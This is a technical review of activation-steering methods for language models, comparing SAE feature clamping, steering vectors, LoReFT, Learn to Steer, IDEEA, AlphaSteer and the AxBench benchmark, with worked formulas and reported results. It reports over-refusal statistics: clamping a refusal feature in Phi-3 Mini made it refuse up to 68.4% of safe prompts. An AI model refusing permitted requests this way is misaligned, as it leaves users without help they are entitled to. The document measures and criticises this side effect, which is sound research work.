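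### The first uses of high clamps

Anthropic gave the first public demonstration of clamping in May 2024 with *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one feature amplified, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. During the 24 hours it was online, the model kept bringing up the bridge or answered as if it were the bridge.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives clamp values as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. Its experiments typically used multiples between −10 and 10, and interesting results usually required values outside the observed range. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely. Clamping a feature outside its observed range is therefore likely to produce off-distribution activations.

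Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which added noise, so they could have missed small losses inside the range.

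Even within the range, the features' effects were not specific. As the factor for a "gender bias awareness" feature rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score increased by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. By contrast, a feature for multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17% at a factor of 5.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer by clamping a refusal feature at a high value. They used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 that were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped candidates at 12 on 250 test questions and chose Feature 22373, which raised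 refusals most strongly and consistently.

The table compares two clamp values with the unmodified model and with a system prompt containing an instruction to consider safety. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised harmful requests.

| | Unmodified | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
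| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The clamp made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, as O'Brien and colleagues intended, and some increase in refusals of safe prompts was to be expected. The losses on general knowledge and arithmetic are harder to explain. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other, and its accuracy fell in every category, including mathematics.

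Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals on unsafe prompts by about 5 points but lowered MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the clamp at 12 removed about three quarters of the model's margin over guessing. A developer who tests only one value could easily miss this drop.

To check whether refusal was a special case, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini. This could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature did, and in one answer the model named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They also clamped a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%. The researchers had no explanation for the damage, but suggested that a larger SAE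 with finer features might cause less. The formula gives at least a partial reason. The refusal feature is presumably inactive on most benchmark questions, so clamping it shifts the activations by the full amount at nearly every token.

### Feature steering against prompting

Prompting is the natural baseline, because a developer can also just ask a model to be funnier or more formal. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared feature steering with prompting on 14 behaviours. Ten were harmless, such as being funny, concise or educational, and four were relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading.

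*Mind the Performance Gap* used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description of a behaviour, the tool generates examples with and without it, finds a short list of SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises a target activation value for each feature. The paper's term "target values" suggests clamping, but the paper does not specify whether the tool sets the features to these values or adds them. The results therefore apply to amplified SAE features in general and can't be used to compare the two operations.

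The test used 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question for every behaviour under four conditions:

- the question alone (control);
- the question with an instruction to show the behaviour;
- Auto Steer with the question unchanged;
- Auto Steer and the instruction together.

This made 171 × 14 × 4 = 9,576 answers per model. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an option, which gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, text to rate. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on coherence and on the behaviour, using criteria it had written for each.

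| | Control | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B:** behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| **Llama 70B:** behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% on the smaller model and from 87% to 73% on the larger one. Coherence also fell, from 4.62 to 2.24 and from 4.94 to 3.89, but the behaviour score rose by 0.36 and 0.46 points, respectively. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

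Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. But their prompts barely changed the 70B model's behaviour score, which rose from 3.09 to 3.11, so it is no surprise that they didn't reduce the model's general capability. A fairer comparison would match the methods on behaviour and then compare accuracy. That requires testing several steering strengths, and the study used only Auto Steer's default. On the 8B model, combining steering with prompting improved behaviour, coherence and accuracy over steering alone, so even there the default use of Auto Steer was not the best option.

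#### Differences between behaviours

Auto Steer raised scores by about half a point on average, but the gain varied widely between behaviours. Academic questions already elicit some of the behaviours, so the "professional" score was about 4.9 out of 5 without any intervention and had almost no room to rise. Being humorous or emotional scored about 1 in the control condition, and Auto Steer typically raised behaviours of this kind to between 4 and 5.

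Steering tended to reduce accuracy most for the behaviours it changed most. With Auto Steer, the 8B model's accuracy was about 61% when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but 33% when steered to be emotional, 32% when humorous and 25% when educational. With 171 questions per behaviour, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. The larger model usually lost less accuracy, though steering it to be motivational reduced accuracy to 36%.

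An educational tone shouldn't by itself prevent a correct answer, and 25% accuracy is no better than guessing. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage more to the steering mechanism than to the behaviours, because prompting for the same 14 behaviours did no harm. Their argument would be stronger if the prompts had changed the behaviours as much as steering did.

#### How the scoring affects the result

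Sprejer and colleagues required the model to mark its final answer with a tag and counted any response without a valid tag as wrong. Missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. The accuracy figures therefore combine wrong answers with failures to give an answer in the required form. Both are failures for a user, but separate counts would make it easier to tell whether steering damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to finish a response.

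The coherence ratings also come from a single language model and were not checked against human ratings. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, gives them some support. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were right 30–35% of the time, and those rated 5 were right 70–90% of the time. But across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30, so a coherence score is a poor substitute for an accuracy test.

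### Clamping or adding

A steering vector along the same feature adds cd at every token, while a clamp adds (c − z)d. Researchers disagree about which is better.

The argument for clamping is that it adjusts to the current activation. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), a study of speech generation, likens adding a steering vector to open-loop control, which applies the same push whatever the result. Over a long output, these pushes can build up and take the model outside its normal range. A clamp's push shrinks to zero as the activation reaches the target. The study uses the projection version of clamping, in which applying the clamp twice has the same effect as applying it once.

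Clamping a feature at a fixed value can strengthen it in one context and weaken it in another, which makes an average effect difficult to interpret. With c = 3, the clamp raises the feature's activation by 2 on a token with z = 1 and lowers it by 2 on a token with z = 5. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds a fixed amount of each feature for this reason.

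The Eiffel Tower Llama makes a direct comparison on one feature. Louapre set out to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, using the layer-15 feature described above, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. The language model GPT-OSS gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and being fluent. Louapre took the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

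He first added the feature's direction to the activations, and the best strength was about half the usual length of an activation at that layer. On 400 prompts, the answers averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The mean combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the tower. Each criterion was rated 0, 1 or 2, and any combined score above zero is at least 1, so a mean of 0.44 implies that at least 56% of the answers scored 0 on at least one criterion.

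Louapre then switched from adding to clamping at the same strength. The model mentioned the tower more, according to both the judge and a count of the word "Eiffel", and the other ratings didn't get worse. Penalizing repeated tokens and sampling less randomly improved fluency further. Steering two or eight features together helped only slightly, perhaps because the features were redundant. Prompting still did better than any of these versions.

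Louapre suggests that clamping may work better because it keeps the feature from becoming too strong when earlier words have already activated it, or because it counteracts other features that suppress the tower, but he tested neither explanation. His result contradicts AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods in which adding was more effective on Gemma models. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply in defence of SAEs, clamps its features.

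Part of the disagreement may come from the size of c. If m is the highest strength a feature normally reaches, then c − z lies between c − m and c. For c above m, the clamp therefore never changes direction, and its push differs from that of adding by at most m/c:

- At c = 10m, the two pushes differ by at most 10%, and at c = 5m by at most 20%.
- At c = 8 and m = 4.77, as in a setting that worked on one of Louapre's prompts, they can differ by 60%.
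- At c below m, the clamp can reverse direction.
- At c = 0, the clamp removes the feature and adding does nothing.

The difference between adding and clamping could easily matter in Louapre's range. On the prompt "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. If the model has just written "Eiffel Tower" and the feature is near its maximum, adding 8 brings it to almost 13, whereas clamping keeps it at 8. On a more open prompt about business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked, so both methods still require testing the strength on varied prompts.

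The choice between clamping a feature and adding a constant should matter much less at the strengths in Anthropic's experiments. This makes an inconsistency in Anthropic's descriptions less of a problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a clamp, while *Evaluating feature steering* refers to that study for details but describes adding a constant. If both use the same units, the two operations differ by at most 20% at a factor of 5, and they are identical wherever the feature is inactive. A factor of 0 is the exception, because clamping to 0 ablates the feature, while adding 0 changes nothing.

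However, multiples of a feature's maximum activation don't transfer well between models. Five to ten times the maximum would be about 24 to 48 for Louapre's feature, but values above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He could not explain why much higher multiples worked in Claude 3 Sonnet. Raj's ratio of the change's length to the activation's length is a safer starting point for a new model.

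### Features that track a behaviour without controlling it

All of this assumes that the researcher has chosen the right feature. Researchers usually look for features that are active when the behaviour occurs. But such a feature may respond to the subject of the text without contributing to the output, in which case clamping it causes side effects without producing the intended change in behaviour.

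Anthropic's bias study ran into this problem. The researchers chose features by the contexts in which they fired. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6% as its factor rose from −5 to 5, while an immigration feature changed it by only 3.9%.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a feature can correlate with a model's output without affecting it. In their simplest example, an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal in natural text, h = (x, x), and the output depends only on the second. The first number therefore predicts the output perfectly, but increasing it alone doesn't change the output. Natural text can't reveal this because the two numbers never differ in it.

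The same problem arises in language models whenever an intervention moves an activation in a direction in which natural examples don't vary. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how the model responds, the natural data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their tests, almost all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions spanned by the observed examples, partly because each group contained at most 11 prompts.

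Someone with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from gradients. The gradient ∇F lists how fast an output F, such as the log-probability of an answer, changes with each number in the activation. For an intervention that changes h by Δ(h), the approximate effect is

α = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

where E is the average over prompts. Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution. Inserting the change made by a clamp at one position gives α = E[(c − z) d · ∇F(h)]. One backward pass per prompt, the computation that training uses to find gradients, supplies ∇F, and for a clamp at several positions the terms add up.

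In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A statistical method selected 39 features for the task based on their activity. Clamping the top-ranked feature to zero barely affected the probability. Clamping the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activation was only a quarter as large, so this feature had been lowering the probability of the answer. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

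The broader tests covered 11 tasks and four models: GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues used a linear probe as the correlational method. The probe is a regression that predicts the output from the activation along the feature's direction at the last token. For the median feature, the model's real sensitivity was 2.8–4.6% of what the probe implied, depending on the model. When clamping a single feature to zero had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in only 17–35%.

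The 17–35% accuracy is below the 50% expected from a coin flip, but the scoring explains much of the gap. The probe read only the last token, where many of the features never fire, so it often predicted no effect, and Guo and colleagues counted that as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

Gradients are less reliable for high clamps, because they describe the effect of small changes and the model's response can become nonlinear as the change grows. When Guo and colleagues increased a feature by its maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. When they increased it by five times the maximum, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* typically used a range that includes this level to obtain visible changes in behaviour.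 Guo and colleagues' tests also measured the probability of a single known answer, which is much simpler than humour or refusal in free text.

A reasonable search therefore begins with features that are active during the behaviour, uses gradients to shorten the list, and then clamps each remaining feature at the intended value. O'Brien and colleagues took the first and last steps, but they ranked the candidates by refusals and measured the benchmark losses only after choosing Feature 22373. Testing every candidate on a small set of MMLU and GSM8K questions would have added little work and might have found a feature that raised refusals almost as much with smaller benchmark losses.

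## Learning a change that depends on the input

A high clamp pushes nearly every activation along the same direction, whatever the text is about. A learned intervention can change each activation differently, because a small trained function computes the change from the activation itself. Training can also find the direction, which replaces part of the search for the right feature. But the developer has to supply training data, and how selective the intervention is depends on those data.

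### Training the target value

The standard example is LoReFT, from *ReFT*. In the common formula, its target is t = Wh + b, so

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

If an activation h has d numbers, R and W each have r rows of d numbers, and b has r numbers. R determines the directions in which h changes, and W and b determine the new values along those directions. Because W multiplies all of h, the new value along each direction can depend on any part of the activation.

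Clamping and steering vectors are both special cases:

- If W = 0, the target is b for every input, which is clamping.
- If W = R, the terms Wh and Rh cancel and h' = h + Rᵀb, which is a steering vector.

Training adjusts R, W and b while the model's weights stay frozen. Each example has a prompt x and a wanted output y of m tokens, and the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p_Φ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p_Φ is the probability that the model gives to a token while the intervention is active. This is the usual finetuning loss. It has no term for other tasks, so nothing in it discourages a change that improves the wanted outputs and harms arithmetic. The model also sees the correct earlier tokens during training instead of its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

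One LoReFT intervention has 2rd + r trained numbers, or 32,772 when d = 4,096 and r = 4. On LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model, *ReFT* trained interventions totalling roughly 2.1 million numbers, 0.031% of the model's parameter count. LoRA, a popular finetuning method that adds small trained matrices to the weights, used 0.826%, about 27 times as many.

LoReFT normally edits only some tokens. In *ReFT*, these are a fixed number at the start and end of the prompt, and the edits affect the answer through later layers and attention. This keeps the extra computation constant however long the prompt is, but the effect may weaken over a long answer. The results are consistent with this. After training on LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense benchmarks with short answers, compared with 74.7% for LoRA. On four arithmetic benchmarks, where the model writes out its reasoning, LoReFT averaged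 42.6% and LoRA 46.9%. The gap was wider on GSM8K, at 26.0% against 37.5%. *ReFT* suggests answer length and task difficulty as possible causes. All these scores come from the kinds of task used in training, so they don't measure capability loss.

### An example with three activations

Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first carries a concept and the second carries the context. The developer wants the concept at 3 when the context is 1, and no change when the context is −1. R is therefore (1, 0), and the learned target is

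t = 2.5 × (second coordinate) + 0.5

which means W = (0, 2.5) and b = 0.5.

| Original activation | Clamp to 3 | Add 4 | Learned target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (7, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | (3, −1) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) |

Clamping gets the first two activations right but forces the concept into the third, where it doesn't belong. Adding 4 leaves the first activation below 3, pushes the second far above 3, and also changes the third. The learned target does what the developer wants in all three cases.

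But the third activation stays the same only because its first coordinate already equals the target, −2. An activation of (3, −1), where the model already expresses the concept in the other context, would become (−2, −1). No other choice of W and b can fix this. The weight on the first coordinate must be 0 to set the concept to 3 whenever the context is 1, because the target can't depend on that coordinate. But the weight must be 1 to leave every activation unchanged when the context is −1, since the target then has to equal the first coordinate. The same W applies to every input, so it can't meet both requirements. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which gives training more ways to tell contexts apart, but the same restriction applies. A gate avoids it by switching off the whole change in contexts where the activation should stay the same.

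The training data need to include cases like the third activation, where clamping to 3 gives the wrong result. Without that activation, clamping to 3 would fit the data perfectly, and nothing in training would favor the better rule.

### One direction for detecting and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, developed a smaller relative of LoReFT called ReFT-r1. It learns a single direction w of length 1 and uses it both to detect a concept and to produce it. The strength of the concept at token i is

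aᵢ = max(0, w · hᵢ)

During training, the method averages the k largest strengths in the text and adds that amount of w to every token:

hᵢ' = hᵢ + (average of the k largest a) × w

The loss is the LoReFT loss plus λ times the sum of the other strengths. The extra term pushes those strengths towards zero, so w is active on only a few tokens, much like an SAE feature. The developer gets one direction to inspect and trains d numbers instead of 2rd + r.

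When Wu and colleagues steer with ReFT-r1, however, they add αw with the same α at every token, so the size of the change depends on the input only during training. Used this way, ReFT-r1 is a steering vector found by training instead of by averaging.

### Choosing a direction for each input

With LoReFT, the size of the change varies, but its direction always lies in the same small subspace. One behaviour can require quite different changes for different inputs. To respond safely, for example, a model should refuse a request for hacking instructions but may need to recommend a financial adviser when asked about investments. A single vector averaged over both kinds of request mixes the two changes.

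#### Predicting the vector with a network

Learn to Steer and HyperSteer train a separate network to predict a steering vector. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, tested the idea on LLaVA-v1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. Their method has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, append a completion that shows the wanted behaviour and, separately, one that shows the opposite. Record the difference z between the activations at the last token.
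2. Train a network g to predict z from the activation h at the end of the original prompt, by minimising the average of ‖z − g(h)‖².
3. At run time, compute g(h) once from the new prompt and add αg(h) at every generated token.

Step 1 is contrastive activation addition with completions chosen to suit each prompt. Nobody can choose suitable completions in advance for every request, so the network predicts the vector they would produce. This small network has two layers and 100 hidden units, and it trains on stored activations without running the main model again. The method adapts the vector to each prompt but uses the same vector for every token of the answer.

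The safety test used 1,531 image-question pairs, with a fifth of them held out. Nine of the twelve categories covered illegal or harmful activities, and the other three covered legal, financial and medical advice. Parekh and colleagues chose the best α for each method among those that lowered the quality rating by less than 10%. The unsafe score in the table is the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged, averaged over its stricter and looser thresholds.

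| | Unsafe score | Refers user to an expert | Quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random vector of similar length | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Average of all the prompt-specific vectors | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Average vector from harmful-request completions | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Learn to Steer | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |

Learn to Steer was best on both behaviours, but on harmful content it only slightly outperformed a fixed vector made for that purpose alone. Its clear advantage was in handling both behaviours at once. The random vector had nothing to do with safety, yet it produced almost half of Learn to Steer's reduction in unsafe answers. Disturbing the model may therefore account for part of the effect of any vector of this length.

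A fixed vector did even worse when the right answer varied from image to image. On the hardest set of questions about whether an object appeared in an image, the average vector lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 76.2%, while Learn to Steer raised it to 79.2%. The vectors for different objects probably point in such different directions that their average is of little use.

#### Picking from a set of stored directions

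Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, get a direction for each input without training anything. They work on the outputs of individual attention heads, and only on the heads whose activations best separate examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. For truthfulness, the method runs as follows:

1. Sort the activations from true answers into a few clusters, and those from false answers into the same number. Wang and colleagues tried between two and six.
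2. Pair each false cluster with a true one and take the direction from the centre of the former to the centre of the latter. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose directions are most similar to each other. With six clusters there are 6! = 720 pairings, so a computer can check them all.
3. At run time, choose one stored direction for the current activation. One version picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, so that the push turns it as little as possible. Another picks the direction that belongs to the nearest cluster.

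Wang and colleagues tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored answers on whether they were both true and informative. Across six models, the version with the smallest orthogonal component improved this score by 34.2% on average, compared with 16.2% for Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds one fixed average direction per head.

For Llama 2 7B, much of the difference is in how many answers were informative. ITI raised the share of true answers from 93.7% to 95.7%, but the share of informative ones fell from 63.0% to 54.9%. With *IDEEA*'s method, 92.9% of answers were true and 84.8% were informative. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a vector that makes the model evasive can look successful if the researcher measures only truth.

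Another method, SEA, beat both versions of *IDEEA* on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. SEA replaces the activation with the sum of two fixed projections of it. The change therefore depends on the activation, as it does with LoReFT, although Wang and colleagues class SEA as independent of the input because the projections are fixed. SEA's results are evidence that a list of directions isn't needed, but not evidence against input-dependent changes in general.

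More freedom in choosing the direction didn't help either. Allowing any false cluster to be paired with any true one for each activation gave a lower score than the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average. The fixed pairing seems to filter out poor directions.

The method's clusters come from activations of the unmodified model. When it intervenes at several layers, changing an early layer alters the activations that later layers receive, and the clusters may no longer describe them. LoReFT is less prone to this problem because all its interventions are active during training, so each can adapt to the others.

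### Making the change vanish on ordinary inputs

None of these methods guarantees that an unrelated request will be left alone. *AlphaSteer* (2025) builds that condition into the mathematics. Its aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests without affecting its answers to harmless ones. The new activation is

h' = h + Δh

where Δ is a d × d matrix. For an ordinary activation, Δh should be close to zero. For a harmful request, it should be close to a fixed refusal vector v. There is no constant term, because a constant would apply to every input.

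The construction uses the null space of the ordinary activations, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. The derivation has four steps.

**Find the unused directions.** Collect N ordinary activations h₁, …, h_N and compute the matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ

For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the average of (u · hᵢ)². It is zero only if every ordinary activation is at right angles to u. The unused directions are therefore the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are zero or, in practice, very close to zero.

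The projection matrix P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are these eigenvectors, keeps the part of an activation h along the unused directions and removes the rest, so Ph ≈ 0 for every ordinary activation in the sample.

**Build the projection into the change.** Write Δ = MP. Then for an ordinary activation

Δh = M(Ph) ≈ 0

for any M of moderate size. Training can choose M freely without losing this property.

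**Fit the harmful requests.** Let xⱼ = Phⱼ for each harmful activation hⱼ, and choose M to minimise

Σⱼ ‖Mxⱼ − v‖² + γ‖M‖²

The penalty γ keeps M small, so that it doesn't magnify whatever remains of Ph on ordinary inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

M = vaᵀ, with a = (Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ + γI)⁻¹ Σⱼ xⱼ

Since a lies entirely in the unused directions, aᵀPh is the same as a · h, and the whole intervention reduces to

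h' = h + (a · h)v

With a single refusal vector v, the method learns only how much of v to add, even though Δ has d² entries. This amount is about 0 for ordinary requests and about 1 for harmful ones.

For example, suppose all ordinary activations have a third coordinate of 0, and a harmful request produces the activation (2, 1, 2). P keeps only the third coordinate, so x = (0, 0, 2), and with a tiny γ, a = (0, 0, 0.5). For the harmful activation, a · h = 1, so it receives the full refusal vector. For an ordinary activation such as (5, −3, 0), a · h = 0, so it doesn't change, even if a developer multiplies the intervention by ten.

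The main practical attraction of a change that depends on the input is that increasing its strength has no effect on inputs where the change is zero, whereas increasing the strength of a normal steering vector alters the activations more on every input. *AlphaSteer* reports that activations from harmless prompts stayed largely in place as the strength rose, and that the method induced refusal more reliably than earlier steering methods under a wide range of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

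The guarantee has limits that follow from the derivation:

- The exact null space may be empty. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, 4,096 linearly independent ordinary activations already use every direction. The developer then has to include directions with small eigenvalues, and the leftover change grows with the strength. If a · h is 0.02 on some harmless prompt, a multiplier of 10 adds 0.2v.
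- The guarantee covers activations like those in the sample. A harmless request in a language or subject that the sample lacks may extend along the supposedly unused directions.
- A harmful request can be steered only if its activation extends along those directions. If it looks just like an ordinary one in this respect, the method adds nothing.
- The amount is linear. In the example, a third coordinate of 1 adds only half of the refusal vector, which may be too little, and a third coordinate of 6 adds three times the full vector, which may be too much.

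*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared AlphaSteer with its own gate-based method on MMLU at many strengths, and found that AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off on all three models tested, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper proposes the competing method, which gave its authors an interest in the result. Still, AlphaSteer would lose nothing on MMLU if its change vanished on every ordinary input, so the choice of ordinary activations deserves as much care as the choice of harmful ones.

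### A direct comparison in AxBench

The tests so far use different models and behaviours, but AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, applies many methods to the same 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half are ordinary answers from the model being steered.

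In the steering test, the model answers general instructions while the method steers it toward the concept. As in Louapre's Eiffel Tower test, the score is the harmonic mean of three ratings (concept, instruction-following and fluency) and runs from 0 to 2. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the ten instructions and reported the score on the other half. The prompting baseline used an instruction written by a language model.

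| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full finetuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference of means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
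| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Prompting did best overall, by a wide margin on the larger model. LoReFT matched prompting on the smaller model and did better than both kinds of weight finetuning, although the full finetuning results cover only 20 concepts. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with finetuning, but it works by changing activations, so their result doesn't show that activation methods as a whole are far behind prompting.

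The difference-of-means score in AxBench may understate how well contrastive activation addition works. AxBench compares two sets of answers that respond to different instructions and come from different models, so the average difference between them probably reflects the instructions and models as well as the concept. In contrastive activation addition, both sides of each pair share their wording.

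AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. It used AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe scored 0.940 for detection but only 0.098 for steering. Choosing SAE features with the labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. These results are consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that features can track an output without controlling it.

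Increasing the strength of any method that allowed it lowered the rating for following instructions. At any given rating, ReFT-r1's responses expressed the concept most strongly. But AxBench doesn't test knowledge or arithmetic, and a response can be fluent and relevant but factually wrong. The scores rank the methods by how well they insert a concept into an answer, so a developer would still have to measure the capability loss.

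### Training or dependence on the input

Unlike an average steering vector, LoReFT is trained on outputs and makes a change that depends on the activation. AxBench suggests that training alone brings a large part of the benefit. ReFT-r1, which is trained, scored more than twice as high as difference of means, although both add a constant vector at run time. LoReFT scored higher still, but it can also use more than one direction, so dependence on the input may explain only some of the remaining gap. Training doesn't guarantee success, though, since a constant vector that Wu and colleagues trained on outputs without the detection part of ReFT-r1 scored 0.026. They also left its length free during training, whereas ReFT-r1's was fixed, so the missing detection part may not be the only reason for the low score.

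Image generators provide a cleaner comparison. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that other developers had improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They froze the original model and trained vectors to reproduce the improved model's predictions. These vectors varied with the layer and the stage of image generation but were the same for every prompt. The vectors recovered 90.0–96.3% of the improvement on six models.

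One model had learned to draw whatever words the prompt requested, which seems to require a different change for each prompt. For this model, the trained vectors recovered 94.4% of the gain, while averaged activation differences recovered 21.5%. Meral and colleagues explain that the frozen model's later computations combine the constant vector with the prompt's activations, so the same vector can affect each image differently.

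Their result may not carry over to language models, and a high reward doesn't mean that the model kept its other abilities. But developers can use a constant vector as a baseline, training it on the same data before they train a function of the activation. If the vector does as well, it is easier to inspect and has fewer parameters to overfit. The function is worth the extra complexity mainly when the behaviour must appear on some inputs and not on others, which a constant vector cannot achieve on its own.

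### The reply in defence of SAEs

In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* challenged AxBench's low score for SAE features, arguing mainly that AxBench used poor labels. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and if a description is wrong, the feature can't produce the described concept, however well it steers. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that label quality was partly responsible for the result.

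The reply's method labels SAE features with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. It measures how often each feature is active in each post, then matches features to tags by a score that penalises both missed posts and false alarms. It drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little estimated influence on the output, and keeps the 50 best matches.

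Several other things changed too:

- It steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, whereas AxBench used layers 20 and 31.
- It clamped the feature, where AxBench's main test added the feature's direction.
- It used SAEs with only about ten active features per token.
- It tested 20 strengths for each feature on 20 instructions. The reply presents a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the strength for each concept.

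With these changes, features for several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting still worked better. Most of the improvement probably came from the labels and the selection of features. In the reply's test of 100 random features with their usual automatic labels, the scores were close to AxBench's, and SAEs with more active features did about as well as sparser ones. The selected features also beat random ones when both kept their automatic labels.

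The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it appears. LoRA's score came from the old concepts, and the reply didn't train it on the new ones. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier to include in an answer. AxBench starts with a list of concepts and measures how well each method can produce them, while the reply starts with the features and keeps those with the most reliable labels. A developer who needs a particular behaviour may therefore find no feature for it. The reply's approach also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well.

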